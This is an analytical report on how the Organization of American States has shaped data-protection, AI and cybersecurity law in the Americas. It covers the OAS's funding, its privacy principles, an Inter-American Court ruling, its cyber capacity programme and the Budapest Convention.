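# The influence of the Organization of American States on AI, data-protection and cyber law in the Americas: assessments and critiques

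## What the OAS can ask of governments, and with what money

The Organization of American States (OAS) is the intergovernmental body of the Western Hemisphere, with headquarters in Washington. The United States and 20 other countries signed its charter in 1948. It is best known for observing elections and protecting human rights, but it has also worked on information law for about thirty years. Its organs run a cybersecurity programme and have issued principles on privacy, and in 2023 they began a framework on data governance and artificial intelligence.

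These texts are soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and declarations that guide governments without legally binding them. A parliament may copy, quote or ignore them, and it can draw on other models, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's binding privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Many countries in the Americas have passed data-protection laws since 2000, and some now have AI laws or bills. It is hard to say how much the OAS has shaped this legislation, partly because people mean different things by "shaped".

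### Members and organs

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization of American States* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, 34 of the hemisphere's 35 independent countries belong to the OAS. Nicaragua, the exception, renounced the charter in November 2021 after the other members declared that its elections that year had no democratic legitimacy. It left two years later.

Two of the 34 members do not take part, so in practice an OAS text applies to 32 participating governments. Cuba has not taken part since 1962, when the foreign ministers suspended it for its alignment with the communist bloc. The members repealed the suspension in 2009, but Cuba said it had no interest in returning. Venezuela's status is less clear. President Nicolás Maduro began a withdrawal in 2017. The National Assembly, then under opposition control and recognised by OAS members as the legitimate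 government, halted it in 2019 and appointed a representative, who left in January 2023. Nobody has represented Venezuela since, and the present government says that the country is no longer a member.

Those governments meet once a year in the General Assembly, which sets policy and approves the budget. Each government has one vote. Most decisions need an absolute majority, but the budget needs two thirds. Between sessions, a Permanent Council of ambassadors handles day-to-day business in Washington. The General Secretariat carries out the decisions of both bodies. Albert Ramdin, a former foreign minister of Suriname, has headed it since May 2025.

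The work on data, cyber and AI is spread across this structure. Privacy belongs mainly to the Inter-American Juridical Committee (CJI, from its Spanish name), an advisory body whose job is to develop international law in the Americas and make national laws more alike. Salazar Albornoz, a former member who led its work on privacy, describes the committee in *El Comité Jurídico Interamericano ante los retos de la era digital* (2022). The member states elect its eleven jurists for four-year terms. The jurists act independently and need not consult governments about a text, though they sometimes do.

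The Inter-American Committee Against Terrorism handles cybersecurity because the OAS treats both terrorism and cyber threats as security threats that cross borders. On AI, the Secretariat's department for public management works with governments on how they use data and technology, and ministers of science and technology meet periodically under the OAS. The main product so far is the Inter-American Framework on Data Governance and Artificial Intelligence (MIGDIA), which consists of a set of guidelines, a model policy and a regional study.

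### From an OAS text to a national statute

OAS members can also use the organization to negotiate treaties, which are hard law but bind only the states that ratify them. The main example is the American Convention on Human Rights, which also shows the limits of this method, since it has been before the US Senate since 1978 without receiving its consent. Salazar Albornoz notes that the Americas still lack a regional treaty on personal data. The OAS has no treaty on AI either.

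The OAS instead has several weaker kinds of text. A General Assembly resolution records what the governments agreed to say. Through it, the Assembly can give orders to the OAS's own organs, but on matters like these it can only invite or encourage the states. The OAS's account of its work on data protection describes several instructions to people inside the organisation. From 1996 the Assembly asked for a series of studies. It later instructed the Secretariat's lawyers to compare existing privacy regimes, with a view to a possible regional framework, and told the CJI to draw up principles.

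CJI principles initially carry only the authority of the committee's eleven jurists. They gain political weight if the Assembly also adopts them, as it did in November 2021 with the CJI's Updated Principles on Privacy and Personal Data Protection. Salazar Albornoz calls that vote an important political expression of basic consensus. But the CJI had sent the Assembly the principles without their annotations, so the governments endorsed only the short statements, not the explanations that a lawyer drafting a bill arguably needs most.

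A model law has numbered articles that a legislature can enact with a few changes. The Model Inter-American Law on Access to Information, for instance, gives people a right to all information the government holds, subject to exceptions listed in Article 40, including one that protects personal data. Guidelines advise a ministry on what to do but leave the drafting to it.

Any of these kinds of text can reach national law by several routes. The simplest is for someone drafting a bill to copy a definition that works. Advice is slower and harder to trace, because an OAS official or consultant may work with a ministry for months and the only sign of it in the bill may be a better clause. After a law has passed, a regulator can cite OAS principles when it explains what a vague duty, such as "adequate security", requires of companies. This changes how companies have to read the statute without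 any change to its wording.

Courts can do something similar. A constitution may protect privacy in a single sentence, and judges who must decide what that sentence means for a database may look to regional principles. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights could also use such principles when it interprets the region's human rights conventions. The Congressional Research Service counts 21 OAS members that accept the court's jurisdiction. If the court read a soft-law principle into a treaty right, the principle would indirectly become binding.

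All of this depends on governments taking an interest, and often they do not. In 2019 the CJI sent the member states a questionnaire on how international law applies to cyber operations between states. Salazar Albornoz reports that only nine replied, several of them only in part. Duncan Hollis, the CJI member in charge of the project, attributed the low response largely to great disparities between countries in legal knowledge and technical skill. The CJI responded with training sessions and then, in August 2022, with a guide for governments still working out their positions, which is about as much pressure as it can apply.

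### Matching content, acknowledged use and difference made

Claims that the OAS has influenced a law tend to run together three things that need different evidence.

*Matching content* means that a national law contains the same rules as an OAS text, whatever the reason. Anyone with both documents can check this. *Acknowledged use* means that a law, a bill's attached memorandum, a regulator or a court cites an OAS text as a source. *Difference made* means that the national rule would have been absent or different without the OAS. Most people mean this third kind when they speak of influence, and it is by far the hardest to show.

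In a hypothetical country, congress passes a law requiring companies to report leaks of personal data. An OAS text recommends the same rule in nearly the same words, but the lawyers who wrote the bill had never opened it. They worked from a translation of the GDPR because local firms wanted European clients. The law would have been the same if the OAS had never existed.

The example is fairly realistic. Salazar Albornoz explains that when the CJI revised its privacy principles, it adapted them to be compatible with the GDPR and with the 2017 standards of a network of Ibero-American regulators. Texts with a common source resemble one another, so a law's similarity to one of them is weak evidence that legislators used that one.

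Acknowledged use is better evidence, since it at least shows that somebody knew of the text. But it can mislead in both directions. A drafter may add an OAS citation to a finished bill because a regional source looks respectable, or an OAS adviser may improve a clause and not be mentioned anywhere. Showing that the OAS made a difference would require something like successive drafts that change after the OAS comments on them, or testimony from the drafters, together with some reason to think that no other adviser would have suggested the same thing.

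### The budget and its largest payer

The OAS can write principles cheaply, but sending experts to a ministry or training the staff of a cyber-response team costs money every year. The advisory route therefore depends most on the OAS's finances.

The OAS has two main pots. The Regular Fund pays for day-to-day operations and comes from membership dues, which depend on each country's national income, with adjustments for debt and poverty. Specific Funds are voluntary contributions that member states and outside donors direct to particular projects. The Congressional Research Service compiled these figures, in millions of US dollars, from OAS budget documents and audits:

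| Year | Regular Fund | Specific Funds | Overhead charge on donations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 7.3 | 157.9 |
| 2024 | 88.7 | 71.4 | 6.9 | 167.0 |
| 2025 | 88.6 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 165.2 |
| 2026 (approved) | 92.0 | n/a | 8.6 | n/a |
| 2027 (proposed) | 98.4 | n/a | 8.9 | n/a |

Specific Funds, which donors give for purposes they choose, made up 42% of OAS spending in 2025 and finance much of its cyber programme. Some of the donors are outside the Americas. The European Union, which is an observer at the OAS and not a member, gave $14.3 million in 2025, more than either Brazil or Mexico paid in.

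The United States owes 49.99% of the Regular Fund for 2026 but has not been paying in full. It paid $29.2 million of the $46.3 million due in its 2025 fiscal year. By 1 March 2026 it had paid $29.3 million of the $46.9 million due for the next, although the administration said that more might follow. The gap in each year is about $17 million, close to a fifth of the Regular Fund. The OAS has little recourse, since its charter does not allow it to take away the vote of a member that fails to pay. Other members are behind too. *OAS renewal hinges on reform political will*, a Trinidad and Tobago Guardian editorial published before the 2026 Assembly, also lists Suriname, the Secretary General's country, as well as Haiti, Dominica, Trinidad and Tobago, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and St Kitts and Nevis.

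Voluntary funding fell faster. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump paused US foreign assistance for a review, and US agencies told the OAS to suspend 49 projects. A year later, the agencies had allowed 18 to resume and terminated the other 31, which had $13.1 million unspent. More than 50 people lost their jobs. The Congressional Research Service estimates that US voluntary contributions fell from $44.7 million in fiscal 2024 to $22.4 million in fiscal 2025.

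In February 2025, Trump ordered the State Department to review US membership of every international organisation, including the OAS. That June, Americas Quarterly reported, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the General Assembly that the OAS had to "prove its relevance" or Washington would reconsider its spending there. In January 2026, Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 35 of them outside the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list did not include the OAS, but it did include a small body linked to it, the Pan American Institute of Geography and History. As of May 2026, the review was still open, and the administration had requested no money for the OAS for fiscal 2027. Congress makes the final decision on that funding, and the administration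 had also requested a flexible $5 billion fund that could cover some international organisations.

A share this large also raises the question of who controls the OAS. Caribbean Life's *Major row at Organization of American States as US exerts pressure* (2026) reported that Caribbean ambassadors accused the US ambassador in June 2026 of demanding a permanent office in the headquarters and a seat in the Secretary General's private meetings. The dispute also involved allegations of mismanagement against Ramdin, who denied them and said he would welcome an independent investigation. The OAS replied that its charter bars its officials from taking instructions from any government.

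Complaints that the OAS has too little money for its tasks predate this quarrel. Its Audit Committee reported in April 2026 that annual budgets had for more than a decade fallen well short of what programmes and administration require, and that the organisation relies too heavily on a few members and donors paying promptly. The Congressional Research Service partly blames the member states, which have repeatedly given the OAS new responsibilities without matching funds. Frank Mora and Josué Fiallo, former ambassadors to the OAS for the United States and the Dominican Republic, write in *The OAS's Existential Challenge*, published in Americas Quarterly, that the regular budget has had little real growth in ten years. They expect that the OAS would not survive in its present form if it lost the US dues.

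Critics disagree about the remedy. Ben Raderstorf and Michael Shifter of the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, argued in 2018 that the OAS should pass its development programmes to institutions such as the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), a regional lender, and concentrate on the rest of its mission. Some Caribbean officials want the OAS to do more development work and put less emphasis on democracy and human rights. AI guidance for ministries could plausibly count as development work or as part of the rest of the mission, and the IDB already publishes its own policy advice.

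The Secretariat does not dispute that money is short. Ramdin has made administrative efficiency and financial sustainability priorities of his term, and the Audit Committee credits the member states with some effort to raise funding and trim mandates. The Secretariat also asked for $98.4 million for 2027, a rise of 7%, which was due for approval at the Assembly in Panama in June 2026, according to Newsroom Panama's *Multilateralism, Democracy, and Venezuela Set the Agenda*. Ramdin said beforehand that the members would approve it. At the current assessment rate, the United States would have to pay about half of that sum.

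## The privacy principles and national data-protection laws

Drafting privacy principles requires little of that money because the CJI's jurists do most of the writing. The committee adopted a first statement of principles in 2012 and an annotated version in 2015.

### Drafting the Updated Principles

The 2015 version was soon out of date. In 2016 the European Union adopted the GDPR, which also covers companies outside the EU that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. In 2017 the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, a group of regulators separate from the OAS, adopted its own GDPR-compatible standards (the Ibero-American Standards). Salazar Albornoz recounts that several countries then passed similar laws, and that in 2018 the General Assembly told the CJI to update its text.

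She led that work from 2019. The committee adapted the text to both models and also asked for comments, which its rules do not require. Seven of the 35 states then in the OAS responded, as did three international bodies. These included the Ibero-American network, so the regulators behind a rival model contributed to the OAS text.

Under the resulting principles, anyone who processes personal data should have a legitimate purpose and, as a rule, the informed consent of the person concerned. They should collect only what the purpose requires, keep it accurate and secure, and hold it no longer than necessary. Sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs, needs extra protection. Under the last principle, states should set up independent supervisory bodies.

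The CJI had sent the principles without annotations, so the governments voted on little more than that. The OAS's *Derecho internacional* (2021), resolution AG/RES. 2974, uses the verb *aprobar*, "approve", for the principles. This is fairly strong language, since it merely highlights the importance of most of the CJI's other recent work. But the only instruction attached to the approval was for the OAS's own Department of International Law to publicise the principles as widely as possible, and the Assembly did not ask any government to change its privacy law.

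In a footnote, the United States objected that many of the concepts came from privacy regimes foreign to the Americas and that many were incompatible with US law. It also feared that wide adoption could restrict cross-border digital trade and stifle innovation. The United States was therefore a large exception to the "basic consensus" that Salazar Albornoz saw in the vote. The resolution also acknowledged that the CJI needed more staff and money for its many mandates, and asked again that its executive secretary's post be restored.

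### How far national laws match

The best available measure of matching content comes from *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, a study by the Colombian law professor Remolina Angarita. He wrote it for the secretariat that serves 22 Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries in Latin America and Europe. The secretariat posted it in June 2026. Remolina Angarita listed principles, rights and other features, and recorded which ones nine international texts expressly include. He then did much the same for the 22 countries' general data-protection laws as they stood on 31 December 2024.

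The OAS text does well on the first three checklists. "Proactive measures" here means duties that prevent harm, such as assessing the risks of a new database before building it.

| Text | Principles | Rights | Proactive measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAS Updated Principles (2021) | 92% | 86% | 80% |
| Ibero-American Standards (2017) | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| GDPR (2016) | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Council of Europe Convention 108+ (2018) | 85% | 71% | 60% |
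| Global Privacy Assembly resolution (2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages come from a checklist that records whether a text names a principle, not how detailed or enforceable the rule is. The GDPR scores lower on principles than the OAS text, although the GDPR binds companies directly and carries fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Remolina Angarita also compared rules on sending data abroad and on the design of regulators, and he does not single out the OAS text as one of the most complete in those areas.

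National laws lag well behind the international texts. Four of the 22 countries (Bolivia, Guatemala, Honduras and Venezuela) had no general data-protection law. The figures need recalculating without Andorra, Spain and Portugal, which are among the 22 but do not belong to the OAS. Spain and Portugal are also in the European Union. Where the published percentages do not show which countries have a feature, the last column gives the possible range.

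| Feature of national law | All 22 countries | The 19 in Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| General data-protection law | 18 (82%) | 15 (79%) |
| Requires privacy by design | 6 (27%) | 3 to 6 |
| Requires an independent regulator | 8 (36%) | 5 to 8 |
| Lists every feature of a sound regulator | 3 (13.63%) | 0 to 3 |

The lower ends of these ranges are more plausible. Spain and Portugal apply the GDPR directly, and it has every feature on the regulator checklist. If both are among the three countries with a full score, at most one of the three is Latin American.

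Only 16 of the 19 countries in the study take part in the OAS, since Nicaragua has left and Cuba and Venezuela do not participate. Of those 16, 13 have a general data-protection law. The 16 are only half of the governments that take part in the OAS, because the study does not cover the United States, Canada, Haiti, Suriname or the English-speaking Caribbean.

The rules that national laws share are the older ones. All 18 general laws require transparency and security, limit the purposes for which an organisation may use data, and give people the right to see, correct and delete their data. Only ten provide for impact assessments. Fifteen give the regulator powers to investigate and punish, but only six require it to have enough staff and money, and only five require it to be free of outside influence.

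This pattern makes it hard to credit the OAS with shaping national laws. All nine international texts, including a set of United Nations guidelines from 1990, limit the purposes for which data may be used, so a national law with that rule could have taken it from any of them. Guatemala, Nicaragua and Brazil also put rules about personal data into their constitutions between 1985 and 1988, before the OAS Assembly began asking for studies in 1996.

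The study therefore shows only matching content. Remolina Angarita says that international texts have served as models for local rules and helped lawyers interpret them, but his checklists cannot show which country drew on which text. He also has a stake in the conclusion that existing rules fall short, though this does not cast doubt on his counts. He discloses that he worked on a 2024 proposal to update the United Nations guidelines and co-wrote a draft privacy treaty for the Americas, and he ends the study with his own proposed amendments to the Ibero-American Standards.

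### The pull of the GDPR

European influence is the obvious alternative explanation for the region's laws. Carrillo and Jackson (2022), in *Follow the Leader*, found that 12 of the 20 Latin American countries they studied had debated or passed data-protection reforms in the five years after the EU adopted the GDPR. Governments in the region were emulating European privacy law well before the GDPR, when the EU's 1995 directive was the standard.

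Scholars disagree about why. The legal scholar Anu Bradford's explanation, which she calls the Brussels Effect, is mainly about markets. Companies that export to Europe adopt its rules to keep their access, and legislatures with similar motives then write those rules into law. Paul Schwartz, another legal scholar, thinks this is too simple, because the EU also negotiates with other governments, its model is easy to transplant, and people elsewhere find its ideas persuasive.

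Latin American legislatures have not copied the GDPR wholesale. Carrillo and Jackson chose a set of its innovations, such as the duty to report data breaches and the right to move one's data to another company, and looked for each in national laws and bills. Legislatures often omitted or altered some of them. They also tended to write broader rules and leave the details to later regulation. This makes the GDPR's influence harder to distinguish from that of the OAS, because a GDPR rule without its detail looks much like an OAS principle. Carrillo and Jackson also distinguish a correlation between texts from proof that one caused the other.

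The data-protection laws passed by Chile and El Salvador in 2024 and Paraguay in 2025 would be good tests of the CJI's influence. Researchers could check whether the memoranda attached to the bills, or the records of committee debates, cite the CJI. Chile's law was still a bill when Carrillo and Jackson wrote, and they described its main changes as in line with the GDPR. Remolina Angarita compared the contents of laws, not their drafting histories, so his results cannot show whether the CJI influenced them. The question is also open for the Caribbean statutes that he did not cover. Until someone finds a citation in the drafting records, a claim that the CJI shaped one of these laws rests only on similarities in content.

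Mexico moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it abolished its independent regulator, INAI, and transferred its data-protection work to a government ministry. INAI had fined companies a total of 46.8 million pesos in 2023 for breaches of the privacy law. Less than four years before the abolition, the OAS Assembly had approved a principle in favour of independent supervision, and Mexico was a member at the time. The approval did not oblige members to keep an independent regulator, so other members had no legal ground to complain.

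### Whether nonbinding rules are too weak

Cases like Mexico's are the best argument that soft law is too weak for this job. Remolina Angarita makes a version of this argument, writing that international texts try to align minimum standards but do not unify the rules. He says his own proposed changes to the Ibero-American Standards would have no immediate effect by themselves. Each country would still have to amend its law, pay for a capable regulator and enforce the rules. He found no public information about enforcement in Ecuador, Paraguay, the Dominican Republic and some other countries.

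Salazar Albornoz's case for soft law is that digital technology changes much faster than states can make international law, so principles can guide legislators and judges in the meantime. The CJI took about three years to revise a text that nobody had to ratify, and a treaty would probably have taken longer, which partly supports her argument. But drafting principles quickly is of limited use if governments can ignore them.

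The OAS can also influence data protection through the courts, a route that critics miss when they look only at legislatures. In October 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in *Miembros de la Corporación Colectivo de Abogados “José Alvear Restrepo” Vs. Colombia*, ruled on the surveillance of CAJAR, a Colombian group of human rights lawyers. Colombian intelligence officers had followed the group's members, intercepted their communications and compiled files on them. The Court had to decide what the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life in general terms, requires of a state that keeps such files.

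The Court recognised a distinct right to informational self-determination, roughly a right to control what others do with one's data. It derived this right from three articles of the Convention, on privacy, freedom of expression and judicial protection. People may find out what data public bodies hold about them and why, have errors corrected, and have data deleted if the state collected them unlawfully or no longer has grounds to keep them. They may also object to harmful uses and obtain a computer-readable copy of their data. States must provide a quick, free and effective procedure for exercising the right.

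In its judgment, the Court adopted the definition of "personal data" in the CJI's Updated Principles, quoted their description of sensitive data, and cited them in at least a dozen footnotes on matters such as consent, accuracy and security. It used the annotated edition, often citing it by page, and so relied on explanations that the CJI had never put to the General Assembly. This suggests that a text can acquire legal weight without the governments' approval.

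The Court acknowledged using the CJI's work, and its judgments bind the states concerned. It is less clear that the CJI affected the outcome, because the Court also cited the GDPR, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a Council of Europe convention and many United Nations reports. EJIL: Talk!'s *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination* explains that the German Constitutional Court first formulated the right in a 1983 ruling on a census. One of the Inter-American judges also noted this in a separate opinion.

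The borrowed definition itself came largely from elsewhere. Its list of the aspects of a person's identity that data can reveal, from the physical and genetic to the cultural and social, follows the GDPR almost word for word. Its list of the forms that data can take, such as numerical, photographic and acoustic, closely follows the Ibero-American Standards. The CJI combined the two and added a couple of items. It seems mainly to have brought European and Ibero-American wording into the region's human rights law under an OAS name. That may still have been useful, because judges interpreting an American treaty might well prefer to cite an American source, although the judges here readily cited European ones.

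The Court ordered Colombia to clean up its intelligence files and give the victims access to them, to amend its 2013 intelligence law and a 2017 decree, and to adopt rules that let people exercise the new right over such files. The effect on other countries is less direct. The states that accept the Court's jurisdiction now know how it interprets the Convention, and in October 2025 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights called on OAS member states to give effect to the right. But the Court set detailed standards only for intelligence agencies, because the case concerned them. It said that the right also covers private databases, without explaining how.

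### A treaty for the region

Five specialists have proposed a more direct remedy, a binding Inter-American convention on personal data. They are Luca Belli (Brazil), Ana Brian (Uruguay, then the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy), Jonathan Mendoza (a former official of Mexico's INAI), Pablo Palazzi (Argentina) and Remolina Angarita. They presented drafts at conferences in Rio de Janeiro in 2023 and 2024 and published the text in late 2024.

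Remolina Angarita sets out the drafters' reasons for a treaty. It would give common rules to countries that have none. It would also cover foreign companies that collect data over the internet from people in the region, which many existing laws fail to do. Finally, it would strengthen the region's negotiating position with the EU, which lets personal data flow freely to places whose protection it judges adequate. Latin American countries now seek that status one at a time, but the drafters envisage a bloc of 34 countries, with about 660 million people, that could negotiate together.

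Much of the draft overlaps with the Updated Principles, including on legitimate purposes, security and the rights of the people concerned. The main difference is in the institutions. National regulators would have to be autonomous, could not take instructions from anyone, and would need adequate staff and powers to impose penalties. An Inter-American Commission for the Protection of Personal Data, made up of those regulators, would promote and protect the rights in the treaty. A further suggestion is to let the Inter-American Court issue binding interpretations of the treaty, so that states would have to check their own laws against its rulings. If Mexico had ratified such a treaty, moving its regulator's work into a ministry would have breached it.

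That strictness is also the draft's main political difficulty, because the states with weak regulators would have to change the most and could decline to ratify it. According to Remolina Angarita's figures, no more than eight of the 19 Latin American countries required an independent regulator by law at the end of 2024, and Mexico has since abolished its own. The new commission would also need money from an organisation whose members already give it more tasks than they fund.

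The United States would be very unlikely to join the treaty, since it objected to the principles even in nonbinding form. The treaty could work without US membership, as the American Convention on Human Rights does. But the Latin American governments would first have to take up a text that five specialists wrote and negotiate it among themselves.

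## Cybersecurity help and national cyber policy

In cybersecurity, the OAS relies more on staff who work directly with governments than on written principles. The General Assembly adopted a cybersecurity strategy for the hemisphere in 2004, and SFLCN's *OAS Assists Jamaica in the development of a National Cyber Security Strategy* traces the present programme to that decision. The programme belongs to the secretariat of the Inter-American Committee Against Terrorism (CICTE). Governments mainly ask it for help with national cybersecurity strategies and incident-response teams.

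A national strategy sets a government's priorities for preventing and handling attacks and assigns responsibilities to agencies. It is normally executive policy, so it may call for new laws but does not create any.

### From request to adopted strategy

The OAS begins by studying the country's situation. Its staff may visit to meet officials, companies, academics and civil society groups, and may hold roundtables, according to *Cyber Security Initiative in OAS member states*, a description published by the GFCE, an international forum on cyber expertise. The programme aims to fit each strategy to the country's laws, economy and culture, according to *OAS Cybersecurity Program*, an entry in the Cybil Portal, an online register of cyber aid projects. The government then decides whether to adopt the strategy.

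Guatemala adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in 2018. CADE's *National cybersecurity strategies*, a page from a civil society project on digital policy, recounts that the government, companies and civil society groups worked on it for almost two years with OAS support. The country's penal code had covered computer crimes such as destroying electronic records since 1996. The Dominican Republic finished a similar process at about the same time as Guatemala, and eight other Latin American countries already had strategies. Luis Almagro, then the OAS Secretary General, called adoption an important first step.

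Later changes are harder to credit to the OAS. Guatemala's police made their cybercrime unit a separate department, but Canadian government evaluators attributed that change to training by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime.

When a government asks for a national response team, the OAS helps to set it up and trains its staff. The team receives reports of attacks, helps to contain them and warns other possible targets. It can also join CSIRTAmericas, a network whose members exchange information about threats around the clock. The Cybil Portal entry counts 29 teams from 20 countries in the network. The IDB's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2025), produced with the OAS and the University of Oxford, counts 52 teams from 22 countries. Most of the growth therefore came from extra teams in countries that already belonged. Colombia alone has eight, five of them military.

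The programme's involvement in national strategies is much better documented than any use of the privacy principles. The IDB report counts 34 efforts to write a national strategy, in 21 countries of the Americas. The OAS supported 21 of these efforts, in 16 countries. Governments made the other 13 without its support, which suggests at least some of the countries it helped would have produced a strategy anyway.

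Attacks also push governments to act. In 2022 the Conti ransomware group attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and severely disrupted public services, and the country became the first to declare a state of emergency over a cyberattack. It then created a central security operations centre and published a new strategy in 2023. An OAS adviser may have improved that strategy, but the attack alone was enough to show the government that the problem was urgent.

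### The maturity reports

The 2025 report is the third in a series, after editions in 2016 and 2020. It grades 30 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean on a model from Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre. The model has five levels:

1. Start-up
2. Formative
3. Established
4. Strategic
5. Dynamic

Each country receives a level for dozens of items, such as the content of its strategy or its courts' ability to handle cybercrime. The model groups these items into 23 factors and five dimensions: policy, culture, skills, law and technology. Governments supply the main data through an online questionnaire. The report's researchers compare the answers with published information and then consult the governments again.

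The number of countries with a strategy has risen in each edition. The 2016 edition found that four out of five countries had none. By 2020, 12 Latin American states had one. The 2025 count is 21, but it appears to include the United States and Canada, which would leave about 19 of the 30 countries graded. IDB president Ilan Goldfajn writes in the foreword that only 13 countries have the institutions, resources or coordination to carry out their strategies effectively, and only nine are equipped to protect critical infrastructure.

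Average scores rose in all five dimensions between 2020 and 2025. Research and innovation is now the weakest factor, and scores also remain low for software quality, the protection of critical infrastructure and the market for security products and services. The two strongest factors both concern legislation. Their high scores do not necessarily reflect OAS success, because a country can pass such laws without first writing a strategy. Antigua and Barbuda has had an Electronic Crimes Act and a Data Protection Act since 2013, but it still had no national strategy in 2025. It is also having to re-establish a response team it once had.

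The OAS and the IDB assess cybersecurity in countries that they also help to improve it. UNICARIBE, a Dominican university that hosted a presentation of the 2025 report, names Carlos Baena, an official in the OAS cybersecurity section, as the report's main researcher. The IDB finances cybersecurity projects and advises on strategies. Both organisations benefit if scores rise, because that suggests their help works, and if gaps remain, because those justify more help. The involvement of Oxford's centre is some safeguard, although it developed its model with the OAS.

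A bigger weakness is that governments supply much of the evidence for their own grades. The report describes the trend as an increase in "perceived maturity". The grades are probably a reasonable guide to which institutions exist, but a less reliable guide to how well those institutions would cope with an attack. They also cannot show what would have happened without the OAS, because the report does not compare the countries the OAS helped with similar countries it did not help.

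### What Canada's evaluators found

Donors have paid for outside evaluations. OAS's *Program and Project Evaluation Reports* lists a 2020 evaluation of the cyber programme in 22 countries and a 2025 evaluation of its second phase in all 34 member states, both with Canadian funding. It also lists a 2025 evaluation, with US funding, of a separate cybercrime project. The list gives their scope but not their findings. Although the evaluators come from outside, an OAS department coordinates such evaluations.

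Global Affairs Canada's *Evaluation of the Anti-Crime and Counter-Terrorism Capacity Building Programs* (2023) is further removed from the OAS, though it comes from the foreign ministry that provided the money. It covers Canada's security aid worldwide from 2015 to 2022, including annual contributions to the OAS, but does not grade the OAS cyber project separately. The evaluators examined 45 projects in Guatemala, Jamaica, Jordan, Niger and Thailand, and held 134 individual and group interviews for these case studies. For each project, they asked whether its trainees had gained the ability, opportunity and motivation to work differently.

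The evaluators found weaker results the further they looked beyond the training. In 71% of cases they found full evidence that planned activities had taken place, in 54% that skills or other capacities had improved, and in 35% that working practices had changed. Where practices changed, all three conditions were usually present. Training alone was often not enough, because people returned to institutions that gave them little reason or chance to use what they had learned.

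The evaluators found some progress in drafting legal and institutional frameworks, including on cybersecurity, in Guatemala, Jamaica and Thailand. Whether this work produced results depended heavily on political support within the country. Political instability, lack of will and unsupportive institutions all held back progress. In their chapter of the 2025 maturity report, Donavon Johnson and Randy Pestana of Florida International University similarly name lack of political will as one of the main obstacles in the region.

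These findings apply to the OAS only indirectly, because most of the 45 projects had other organisers and many had nothing to do with computers. But the OAS programme also relies on training and advice, and its published results mostly count activities. The Cybil Portal entry lists more than 15,000 people trained, over 20 publications and 17 national strategies. By the Canadian evaluators' standard, such figures do not show that the work changed what governments do.

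### Donors and their priorities

The programme depends largely on voluntary contributions. Cybil Portal's *Canada’s support to the OAS and its Member States* describes the second phase of Canadian funding, which ran from 2019 to 2024. The funding's stated aim was to reduce threats to Canada while promoting an open and secure cyberspace. These goals are compatible, since criminals can attack Canadian targets through badly protected computers elsewhere. But a small country might prefer to spend the money protecting its hospitals, which would do little for Canada.

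The emphasis on women's participation may also partly reflect the donor's priorities. Canada's project funded training and travel for government representatives at United Nations cyber negotiations, mainly through a fellowship for women. In the same period, Global Affairs Canada was making gender equality a larger part of all its security aid. The OAS programme now lists more than 2,000 women trained in cyber exercises among its results. The OAS may well have wanted to promote women's participation anyway, but donor money made it easier.

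Projects that depend on donors are also hard to sustain. The Canadian evaluators found that their ministry took six months on average to sign a project agreement after a committee recommended it. Partner organisations told the evaluators that delays in renewing funds made it hard to keep staff and maintain relations with the governments they were helping. US funding has been less reliable still. The US Agency for International Development helped launch a project for a Caribbean cyber strategy to 2030, but the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

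To address the funding problem, CICTE's member governments issued a declaration encouraging states to contribute voluntarily and urging that the OAS Regular Fund, which has its own shortfall, provide the necessary resources. Another text proposed a dedicated OAS cybersecurity fund, open to observers and international organisations as well as members. Such a fund could spread the cost among more donors, but it would still depend on their goodwill. On priorities, the programme says it tailors its help to each country. That gives governments some say, but they can choose only from what funders have agreed to support.

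### The questionnaire on international law

The CJI's project on cyber operations between states had a different purpose. Hollis explains in *Improving Transparency*, his final report on the project, that he wanted to find out where states agreed on how international law applies to these operations. Enough agreement could serve as evidence of what the law is. No treaty sets specific rules for such operations, so governments have to decide how older rules apply. They disagree, for example, about whether an intrusion violates another state's sovereignty and whether an attack that kills nobody can count as a use of force.

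The 2019 questionnaire drew only nine replies, so it produced little such evidence. The 2022 guide, which Salazar Albornoz prepared as Hollis's successor, was meant to make it easier for governments to answer. It sets out what governments in the region have said about each disputed rule, so that a foreign ministry with few specialists has something to start from.

Few governments have followed the guide with a published position. When Salazar Albornoz wrote in 2022, only three of the 26 states worldwide that had issued one were in the Americas: Brazil, Canada and the United States. Costa Rica published its position in 2023, bringing the regional total to at least four. The guide may have helped Costa Rica, but the ransomware attack of the previous year had also given it a strong reason to consider the subject. Other governments may have used the guide internally or in United Nations negotiations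 without publishing anything. A government may also stay silent deliberately, to keep more freedom in how it responds to an attack.

### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that non-European states can join. Its members must criminalize acts including breaking into computers, interfering with data and computer fraud. They must also give investigators powers to preserve and obtain electronic evidence, and cooperate with other members' investigations. At least eleven OAS members have joined, including the United States, Canada, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Colombia.

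The Budapest Convention's effect on a statute can be easy to document. Chile joined the convention in 2017 and replaced its old computer-crime law with Law 21.459 in 2022. The new law's official title lists adapting other legislation to the convention among its purposes. Chile thus explicitly acknowledged using the convention, and its treaty obligation gives good reason to think that the convention also made a difference. The OAS has helped to write strategies, but the evidence for its cyber programme includes no comparable statute.

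The comparison favours the treaty partly because its scope is narrower. It covers crimes, evidence and cooperation between investigators, but not how to organise a response team or protect a power grid. States that join also already want such rules, so some would have changed their laws without the treaty.

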